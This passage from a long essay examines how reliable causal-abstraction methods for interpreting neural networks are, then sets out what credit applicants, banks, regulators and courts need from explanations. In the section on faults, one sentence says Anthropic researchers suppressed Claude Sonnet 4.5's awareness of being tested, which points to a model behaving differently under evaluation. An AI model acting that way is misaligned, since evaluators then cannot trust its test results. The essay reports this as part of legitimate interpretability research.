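The theorem doesn't apply if the analyst permits only rotations. But that restriction assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store each variable in a flat subspace of the hidden values, such as a line or a plane. Some small networks provide evidence against this hypothesis. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time) that use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's length to store the symbol's position. They also say that nobody has yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large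 language model.

Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. They may miss variables that the network uses if they keep the restriction, or find variables that it doesn't use if they drop it. There is no accepted rule for weighing a score against the complexity of the map used to get it.

### Perfect scores for untrained networks

An existence proof does not show that anyone would find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map: one that leaves the hidden units unchanged, one that rotates them, and one that passes them through a reversible neural network. They varied the power of the last kind by changing the network's size.

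One task is to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, which they do if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A small network learned to do this almost perfectly. When the maps were rotations, the scores for the two algorithms that compare pairs fell sharply in the network's third layer, which an analyst could take as evidence about where the network does the comparison. With the more powerful maps, the scores were near the maximum in every layer, so the apparent location depended partly on the choice of map.

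Sutter and colleagues then ran the search on networks with random weights, which the theorem doesn't cover because they can't do the task. The most powerful map still reached an IIA of over 80% on a yes-or-no question.

The language task was to complete a sentence with the right name, as in the GPT-2 Small experiment with Mary and John. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. The team used language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Pythia's developers published copies of the models saved at many points in training. With random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100%.

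An untrained network can't be using an algorithm for a task it can't do, so a network can get a perfect score without having any mechanism for the task. The map, a neural network trained on the algorithm's answers, probably learned the task itself and used the random network only to carry information.

Training reduced how powerful the map had to be. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A reversible network of eight layers matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. One- and two-layer versions matched it perfectly only later in training. Rotations came close only for the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. The complexity of the simplest map that works may therefore be more informative than the best score. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitive but say they can't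 justify it formally. They also report that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

Two further results make the problem less severe. An algorithm that first copies one object and then computes the answer scored about 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem covers it. Sutter and colleagues think this was because their reversible network was too small. When the training and test sentences used different names, the learned map failed on the test set. It had apparently memorised facts about particular names, which a test on new sentences with familiar names would not reveal.

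### Which maps count

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still defend causal abstraction by separating implementation from explanation. For implementation, they allow any map, because people can use even a contrived one to work out how to change the network's internal values to get each output that the algorithm predicts. In that minimal sense, the adding network implements all three algorithms. Whether an algorithm also explains the network's behaviour depends on what people want the explanation for.

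If the aim were to describe one fixed network on one fully listed set of inputs, they doubt that anyone could ask for more. But people usually want to predict what a network will do on inputs they haven't tried, after further training, or on a task that isn't completely defined. An explanation is good to the extent that it helps with those predictions. The maps that matter are therefore those that reflect how the network itself handles new inputs, which a lookup table can't do because it has no entry for a new name.

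Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps. Finding the variables in a network helped predict how it would behave on variants of a task, such as a price check in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues regard this result as a partial justification for linear maps, though they expect the right restriction to differ between kinds of system and task.

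If this reply is right, the main objection still stands, because a high IIA on familiar inputs doesn't identify a mechanism. But an evaluator can test whether the map generalises to new inputs. The weakness of this test is that the result depends on which new inputs are chosen. The maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments generalised to unseen sentences but not to unseen names. A bank would have to decide in advance which differences between this year's and next year's applications the explanation must hold across.

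Geiger and colleagues also exaggerate how hard the contrived maps are to find. They write that multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. These networks did fail to learn the maps for the algorithm that copies one object, but the same method produced near-perfect maps for the language task in networks with random weights.

*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear maps can mislead, because some connect causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable the researcher was looking for. The linear map for a + b in the adding network does this. More flexible maps make the problem worse. In one test, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding a parasitic imitation doesn't prove that the real variable is missing, because the network may store it non-linearly. *Parasite Features* therefore recommends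 trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, and then checking whether the pathway they find is genuine.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three safeguards, and admits that they reduce the problem without eliminating it:

- The abstraction must be constructive, so the groups of detailed variables can't overlap.
- The test penalises a map that silently ignores a causal influence.
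- The tester intervenes on several variables at once, which can reveal interactions that single changes miss.

Another approach is to look for experiments for which the rival accounts predict different results. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, start with a list of accounts that fit the existing data. Their procedure finds an intervention for which the remaining accounts make different predictions, runs it on the real system and discards the accounts that predicted wrongly. It stops when no permitted intervention up to a chosen cost can separate the remaining accounts. If the true account was on the original list, every remaining account then makes the same predictions as the true one for all permitted interventions up to that cost.

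The test used images of three handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink was correlated with the size of the number. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when one digit was edited, their answers differed from the label implied by its shape in 26% of cases. A network that relies on shape can't be distinguished from one that relies on colour using the original images, but an average of 13.6 edits per image was enough to certify what a given network was responding to.

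The guarantee depends on which candidates are listed. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, certificates that covered interventions on that unit could be wrong without any warning. Twenty additional random interventions refuted only 69% of these certificates. The procedure also certifies only that results match, so it would treat the three algorithms for the adding network as equivalent, because they give the same results for every edit to the network's hidden layer once each has its own map. That may be enough for a bank that only wants to predict the effects of edits.

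### A swap that activates a silent unit

Rotations can also mislead when the swap creates a state the network does not normally reach. Researchers often suspect that a network stores a variable along one direction in its hidden values, spread over many units. To test this, they use subspace patching, which replaces the activity along that direction with the activity from another run and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) shows how this method can make a direction appear to store the variable when it does not.

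Their example is a network with three hidden units, and the following weights reproduce its behaviour. For an input x, the units are

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

and the output is y = 2h₂ + h₃. The third unit does all the work. The first is disconnected, because the output ignores it. The second is dormant: the output would respond to it, but it is 0 for every input.

The analyst runs the network on x = 1 and uses values from a run on x = 5. She tests the diagonal direction in the plane of h₁ and h₂, which raises both units equally. In that plane, the first run is at (1, 0) and the second at (5, 0). Their components along the diagonal are (0.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 2.5). Replacing one with the other moves the first run to

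(1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) + (2.5, 2.5) = (3, 2)

| Values taken from the run on x = 5 | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂, along the diagonal only | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂, completely | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network carries nothing along the diagonal, but the analyst may conclude that it carries x there, because the diagonal swap changes the output exactly as swapping h₃ does. The swap uses the variation in the disconnected unit to push the dormant unit to 2, a value it never takes on any input. Replacing both units completely has no effect, since h₂ is also 0 in the second run.

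A warning based on the size of the edit would miss this because, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out, such a swap never moves the state further than the distance between the two original runs. Here the edit has a length of about 2.8, and the runs are about 5.7 apart.

Makelov and colleagues propose better checks. One removes the disconnected part of the direction and repeats the swap. In the example, this leaves h₂, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect vanishes, showing that it was an illusion. If the effect had survived, it would have been evidence for the direction. Another check compares how much ordinary inputs vary along the two parts of the direction. A part that hardly varies on real inputs is unlikely to carry information about them.

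The problem also occurs in language models. When a model had to complete a sentence with the right name, intervening on one misleading direction in a block of the network reduced its preference for that name by 46.7%. *Whose Effect Is It?* contrasts this with a figure of −8% for replacing the block's entire activity, but adds that the direction Makelov and colleagues endorse as genuine also has a larger effect than replacing all the activity at the same place. When a part has a larger effect than the whole, that is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an illusion, perhaps because different parts of the activity can push the output in opposite directions.

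Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, Wu and colleagues argue that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a direction, and that they depend on the definition of causation. In the example, the diagonal gives the analyst control over the output, so an engineer could use it to steer the network, but an auditor could not use it to learn how the network processed an applicant's form, because h₂ was 0 throughout.

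### Real values in unreal combinations

Every value in an interchange intervention comes from a real run, but the combination may be new to the network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a circle. Suppose two units always take values within a distance r of some centre. One run has the values (r, 0) and another has (0, r), measured from that centre. Taking the first unit from one run and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

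√(r² + r²) = r√2

This is 41% further out than any natural state. They prove that the same thing happens for almost any shape of region, given enough swaps of individual units. The exception is a box whose sides line up with the units, because every combination of permitted values is then also permitted.

Grant and colleagues also measured three common methods on real networks. The first adds the average difference between two groups of runs, the second replaces hidden values with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and the third is the search for rotations that Wu and colleagues applied to Alpaca. All three produced states whose distribution differed from the natural one. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't by itself invalidate any conclusion drawn with these methods.

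Whether an unnatural state does harm depends on the claim. Suppose the next layer multiplies the hidden values h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds an unnatural component v for which Wv = 0. Then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and nothing later in the network changes. In other cases, the altered state activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave silent, as in Makelov and colleagues' example, and the output happens to confirm the hypothesis. Or it changes something that the test doesn't measure. An evaluator who checks only whether a credit model approves or refuses might not notice that the intervention had also altered how it would respond to a different form. A state can also be harmless for a claim about the final output and misleading for a claim about an intermediate layer.

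Grant and colleagues add a penalty while the alignment map is being learned. The penalty grows as the altered states diverge from natural ones, so the search favours directions that keep them close. In the Alpaca setting, this reduced the divergence without changing the accuracy of the interventions. A version that applies the penalty only to the directions thought to carry the variable improved performance on unfamiliar cases in artificial tasks. Grant and colleagues call this an initial step. It reduces all divergence because they don't yet have a way to target only the harmful kind.

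Requiring natural states also doesn't solve the problem of rival algorithms. In the adding network, suppose the map for a + b keeps the difference between the first two hidden numbers as its third coordinate. The swap in the first row of the table then leaves the hidden values (6, 7, 16), the same values the network produces for the input (6, 7, 3). This state is natural, but the algorithm is still a poor description of the network.

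### Parts that compensate

Removing a component can also mislead because the rest of the network may respond to its absence. McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer often compensated, which they named the Hydra effect. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, a training method that switches units off at random and so favors networks with spare capacity. They found a second form of compensation in late layers that normally reduce the score of the model's most likely next word.

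Suppose one head adds 3 points to the score of the right name, and a later head responds by subtracting 1, so the total is 2. If an analyst removes the first head, the later head has nothing to respond to, so its contribution rises from −1 to 0 and the total becomes 0. The total falls by only 2, although the first head was contributing 3. The later head makes up the difference by no longer subtracting, not by supplying a stored copy of the answer.

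*Copy Suppression* (2023) measured this in GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task. After removing the three heads that copy the name to the output, the researchers compared each later head's contribution before (x) and after (y), and calculated its share of the total compensation:

share of head c = (y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

Two heads that normally push the name's score down accounted for 39% of the compensation. Other components accounted for the rest.

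*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looked at individual heads in several models, using ordinary text instead of a single task. Many heads in later layers showed imperfect compensation. Removing one usually still changed the output, but by less than the head had been contributing. This was true even of heads in the last layer, which have no attention or processing layers after them, so later heads can't be the whole explanation for the compensation.

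Removal experiments remain valid for finding out what the network would do without a component, which is what an engineer who wants to delete it needs to know. But they don't measure what the component does when it is present. A component whose removal has no effect may still be central to every ordinary run, in which case an auditor who dismissed it would misunderstand how the network reached its decisions.

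### How often researchers state their assumptions

Each of these problems corresponds to an assumption that a researcher could state and test: the map is no more flexible than the network's own way of storing information, the swap activates no silent pathway, and other components don't compensate. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers do this. Identification means showing that the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one answer to a causal question. Lin and Liu argue that researchers often report a good test score instead, and that a score shows what changed after an intervention but not why only one mechanism could explain the change.

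They first examined ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and related methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some informally. The other four stated none. No paper included a test that could have refuted an assumption, but three reported partial checks. Five treated a score as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim, and three did so with some caveats. The remaining two, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, made the distinction clearly and were mainly about how such scores fail.

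None of the 30 papers in a wider sample was marked as having such a section either. This is weak evidence that the papers lack one, because the two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, year, venue and type of method, and an abstract rarely mentions a section on assumptions. The coders also agreed on how much each paper disclosed in only 57% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for identification, depending on how they resolved the disagreements.

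The original ten papers are better evidence because the coding drew on their main text, but only one person did the coding and the sample was hand-picked. Even if ten papers had been chosen at random and none had such a section, about a quarter of all papers could still have one. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the sample can't show how common the problem is. Requiring a dedicated section is also a demanding standard, since a paper can state its assumptions elsewhere.

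Their better argument comes from cases where an unstated assumption later failed a test. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders often assume that the autoencoders recover the network's own features. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. The set of features therefore depended partly on the size the researchers chose.

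Lin and Liu want papers that make causal claims to say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports the claim, number the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what follows if an assumption is false. Joshi and colleagues ask for similar things, but Lin and Liu put more weight on where the information appears. For the circuit that completes names in GPT-2 Small, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate a parallel pathway, and that the preference for one name over another is the right thing to measure. Lin and Liu accept that such lists could turn into boilerplate. To prevent this, they would have authors give, for each core assumption, a test, an estimate of how the conclusion would change if the assumption failed, or a description of the result that would count against it.

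## What companies, regulators and users need before they trust a model

Even if a seller states and tests its assumptions and produces a correct causal account of its credit network, the people who have to rely on the network may find the account of little use. The bank's validator wants to find the network's faults and know where it will fail next. An applicant who is refused credit wants grounds to challenge the decision. If a network harms somebody, a court has to decide who pays. Lawmakers and bank supervisors have already set out some of what these people can demand, and researchers have run experiments on how people use explanations.

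### A €10 phone contract

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, although its profiling had marked her as unable to afford the contract.

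A court in Vienna asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in the case, C-203/22, lists the expert's minimum:

- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth and address;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the company assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

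The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the other information. With this information, CK could have changed one value and recalculated her score to answer her own what-if questions. That works for a scorecard with a dozen factors, but the formula for a deep network would consist of millions of weights.

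In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company using automated credit assessment must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person assessed can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The Court adds that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

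So the Court suggests a counterfactual explanation but does not require one. The judgment's summary of what a person may require, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, does not include how different data would have changed the result. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, reads the judgment as creating a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works, so that people can give their view of a decision and challenge it. A company that does offer a counterfactual can produce it by changing a field on the form and rerunning the network, without a causal model of the hidden layers.

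The Court's main requirement, that a company explain which data it used and how, protects applicants better than its suggestion that a company supply a counterfactual. Suppose a model gives 2 points per £1,000 of income, subtracts 10 for living in district P, and approves anyone with at least 55. An applicant from P who earns £28,000 scores 46. The bank can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with £4,500 more income. She would also have got it with an address outside P, which would have given her a score of 56, and she would want to tell a lawyer about that. If the bank only has to supply one counterfactual, it can mention her income and leave out her address. Under the main requirement, it would have to disclose that her address counted against her.

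The words "actually applied" also matter for surrogate models. Where a surrogate's output differs from the network's, the surrogate describes a procedure that the bank did not apply to the applicant. The Court did not rule on surrogates, but a bank that relied on one would take a legal risk that it could avoid by querying the network directly.

CK could tell that something was wrong with her explanation because she had been refused despite a good score. Most false explanations won't contain such an obvious contradiction. The Court provides for some outside checking by requiring a company that claims trade secrets to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a general rule that denies access to trade secrets. An authority that obtained a working copy of the model could rerun CK's case with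 changed data, which is a far stronger check than reading the company's description. It is unclear whether authorities have the staff to do this.

### Article 86 and the moving dates

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a further right to an explanation. It applies when a company or public body bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she thinks it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain an explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules* by Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade body. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it matters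 most where a human makes the final decision and the GDPR's rule on automated decisions may not apply.

The phrase "the role of the AI system" raises a causal question that a study of the network can't settle, although nothing in this wording requires a counterfactual. Suppose a loan officer sees a score of 590 and refuses an applicant. The network's role depends on whether he would have approved her if the screen had shown 640. If he would have refused anyway because of an old court judgment on her file, the network played almost no role, however accurately someone can describe its hidden units. The bank could test how much scores usually affect its officers' decisions by giving them the same files with different scores.

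It is harder to say when anyone can use the right in Article 86. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems, and the main duties that go with them, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. It did not change Article 86. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision on dates, still gives 2 August 2026 as the date for everything without a special one. Article 86 therefore formally applies already, but to a class of systems whose classification rules won't apply until December 2027.

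The grace period for older systems makes this worse. According to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a company that lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. The exemption in the amended text is broader than the summary suggests. The whole Act applies to operators of these older systems, including the banks that use them, only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, the text might mean that a bank that leaves its 2026 credit network unchanged never owes anyone an Article 86 explanation.

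I doubt that the legislators intended this result.

According to the recital that explains it, the grace period is meant to give providers, the companies that build the systems, enough time. But Article 86 binds the company that uses a system. A court could rely on that difference to hold that the right in Article 86 still applies. The court would also have to decide whether retraining a network on new data changes its design.

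Guidance and enforcement are also unfinished. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, that the final ones are due by August 2027, and that few member states had notified their contact points for supervision. For now, an applicant rejected by a credit model is better off relying on the GDPR.

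### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

For decades, Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has required a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The official commentary on the regulation requires the actual reasons, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. But the lender can give a reason such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against her.

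The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. An invented scorecard with a pass mark of 50 shows that the choice matters:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
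|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | 2 | 30 | 10 |
| Repayment record | 15 | 24 | 9 | 20 | 5 |
| Time at address | 5 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 52 | 12 | 58 | 18 |

Both methods are lawful, but the first makes her repayment record the main reason and the second makes it her income. The comparison group serves as the baseline, as in a saliency map. In a scorecard that adds up points, each shortfall is the factor's marginal Shapley value with the sign reversed. Attributions therefore satisfy the regulation, and a lender can comply without telling the applicant what would have got her the loan.

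A network does not give each field a fixed number of points that a lender could compare. The commentary also accepts other methods whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes, but it is unclear what counts as similar when the effect of income depends on everything else on the form. A SHAP chart will produce a list of reasons, but Bilodeau and colleagues showed that income can receive a large attribution even when a higher income would lower the score. A lender can test each proposed reason by improving the value in that field and rerunning the network. It should also test pairs of fields, because when either of two flaws is enough for a refusal, an applicant who fixes only one will still be refused.

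### What bank supervisors look for

Regulation B helps applicants only after a refusal, but supervisors want banks to find bad models earlier. *What Model Risk Guidance Update Means For Banks* (Coleman, Stapleton and Naimon, 2026) reports that on 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced the model risk guidance in place since 2011. Under the old guidance, validators evaluated whether a model was conceptually sound, monitored it in use, and compared its predictions with outcomes. Its replacement, SR 26-2, keeps validation and monitoring but ties the effort to a model's materiality, meaning how much money depends on the model and what the bank uses it for. Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* adds that the agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with complex credit models may need to follow it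 too.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. KDOA (2026), a consultancy that sells help with such guidance, points out that it still covers the conventional machine learning that banks use for credit and fraud. Researchers have aimed most of their recent causal work at language models, which the guidance excludes. The credit networks it covers take a few dozen named inputs, and a validator can learn a lot about these networks by changing the inputs and rerunning the model.

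The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap in November 2026 with a framework for examiners evaluating banks' use of what it calls "super intelligence", including in credit decisions (OCC, 2026). National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* stresses that the framework creates no new requirements. Its sixteen components include testing, performance monitoring, human control, vendor risk and records good enough to reconstruct important actions. None of their headings mentions explanation or interpretability. An examiner may well ask about both under testing or documentation, but the framework is structured to limit and reverse the damage a system can do, whether or not anybody understands the system.

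A causal account can still help a bank do what supervisors want. Mondaq's article describes good monitoring as detecting deterioration before losses emerge, which is difficult when a loan takes years to go bad. Return to the network that approves every home owner, in a town where ownership matches a clean repayment record for 95% of applicants. A bank that knows what the network responds to can track this match on incoming forms. With 400 applications, the standard error is

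√(0.95 × 0.05 / 400) ≈ 0.011

or about one percentage point, so a fall to 60% would be unmistakable long before the first default. A bank without this knowledge would have to monitor every field and every combination of fields, and would get many false alarms.

The other use is finding dependencies that several models share. Under SR 26-2, banks should consider aggregate risk, which arises when models share assumptions or vendors. Suppose a bank's models for lending, fraud and loss reserves each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, all three fail together about once in 8,000 years. If all three fail when local house prices collapse, they fail together once in 20 years. Good performance records compiled while prices were rising look the same in either case. Finding the shared dependence requires changing house prices in the inputs of all three models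 and comparing the results, but not mapping the models' hidden layers.

### What people do with a correct explanation

Validators, loan officers and doctors also have to use explanations well, and the evidence on whether people do so is discouraging. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The models made identical predictions, but some participants saw a black box and others saw the whole formula, with either two or eight features.

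People who saw the model's formula, a linear regression, had a complete and correct account of how each input affected the output, which nobody can offer for a deep network. Those who saw the formula with two features were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its advice more closely when it was good. People who saw the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. A seller that makes its causal account more accurate does not solve this problem.

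In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues studied decisions in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews or answered law-school admission questions. Those who had the AI's advice did better than either the people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve their results further, but made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

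That pattern can be more dangerous than the flat average suggests. Take 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and some invented acceptance rates:

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Correct decisions, model 80% accurate | Correct decisions, model 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 95% | 50% | 860 | 770 |
| With explanations | 97% | 60% | 856 | 742 |

While the model is 80% accurate, the explanations barely change the total number of correct decisions, so a trial would probably show no effect. If accuracy later drops to 60% and people keep accepting the model's advice at the same rates, the explanations lead to 28 fewer correct decisions. The extra acceptance didn't depend on the model's ability, so it isn't warranted trust.

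In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) came closer to testing causal explanations in particular. They gave 127 volunteers a simple system that judged whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit, with causal explanations, counterfactual ones or none. People who read counterfactual explanations predicted the system's decisions better than those who had no explanation, but no better than those who read causal ones. Yet the counterfactual group reported more satisfaction and trust than the causal group. Trust differed even though the two groups predicted about equally well, which is a good reason not to accept trust ratings as evidence that an explanation works.

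*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) reports the best result in favour of causal explanations. The researchers built a structural causal model of a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II and used it to explain the program's moves to people. In a study with 120 participants, those who got the causal explanations predicted the program's behaviour better than those who got the alternatives. Prediction is an objective test and the right kind of evidence, but predicting a program's normal moves doesn't show that a person can tell when it is about to make a bad one. Also, neither this study nor the one on alcohol limits included saliency maps.

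Saliency maps have done poorly in experiments, so an alternative has a low standard to beat. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge image classifiers with various defects. The participants mostly failed to identify the defective ones from attributions and relied on the predicted labels. Adebayo and other colleagues reported in 2022 that attributions were also ineffective at revealing a network's reliance on an irrelevant cue that the user didn't already suspect, especially an invisible one such as a slight blur. A hospital therefore has less reason to expect a map to reveal that a model relies on a watermark nobody has thought of. To compare the two kinds of evidence directly, researchers could break some of the networks, give one group of people maps and another the measured effects of edits to the same images, and count how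 many broken networks each group rejects.

An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *"How do I fool you?"*, built explanations of a biased model for bail decisions that closely reproduced its predictions but omitted the features that made it objectionable. Domain experts who saw these explanations were more willing to trust the model. The explanations could match the predictions and still mislead the experts because inputs correlated with the omitted features could stand in for them. Intervening on the omitted features would have exposed the problem, provided that someone other than the explanation's author chose what to test.

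### Faults, challenges, failures and liability

Causal methods meet the need to find faults best, because one clear case is enough. If erasing a watermark from one scan changes the diagnosis, the hospital has found a fault without needing a surrogate model, an alignment map or a theory of the whole network. Interventions on a network's internals can also cast doubt on its test results, as they did when Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. A search that finds no faults is much weaker evidence that a model can be trusted, because it covers only the changes that somebody thought to make.

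An applicant who wants to contest a bank's decision needs more than a correct account of how her data affected the output. That account can prove that the network used her postcode, but the bank may reply that residents of that postcode really do default more often. They would then be arguing about evidence on default rates and about what discrimination law allows. The network's internal mechanisms seldom matter to such an argument, and learning which hidden unit carried the postcode would not help the applicant.

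To predict failures, the bank has to combine the causal explanation of the model with facts about the people it will lend to, as it did when it tracked home ownership on the forms. For large networks, nobody has yet shown that such explanations predict failures better than an equal amount of ordinary testing.

A causal account of a network helps least with deciding liability. Suppose a hospital's network has learned to associate one clinic's watermark with healthy patients, and it misses a tumour on a marked scan. If an engineer erases the mark and the network then reports the tumour, the watermark caused the miss. Before awarding the patient compensation, a court would usually also ask whether the radiologist would have acted on a warning and whether earlier treatment would have helped. It would then have to decide who was responsible for preventing the mistake, since the supplier chose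 the training images but the hospital may have ignored an instruction to crop them. That depends on contracts and duties of care, which experiments on the network can't reveal.

European law will also let some claimants win without a causal account. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured person to prove her case, and she shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume that defect or link, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it wouldn't help someone who was only refused a loan. Where it applies, the manufacturer has more reason than the claimant to be able to explain the network.

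To rebut such a presumption by rerunning the case, the manufacturer needs the exact weights in use on the day, the original scan, any processing applied to it, and any random numbers the network used. A supplier that has since retrained the network and deleted the old version can't rerun the case.
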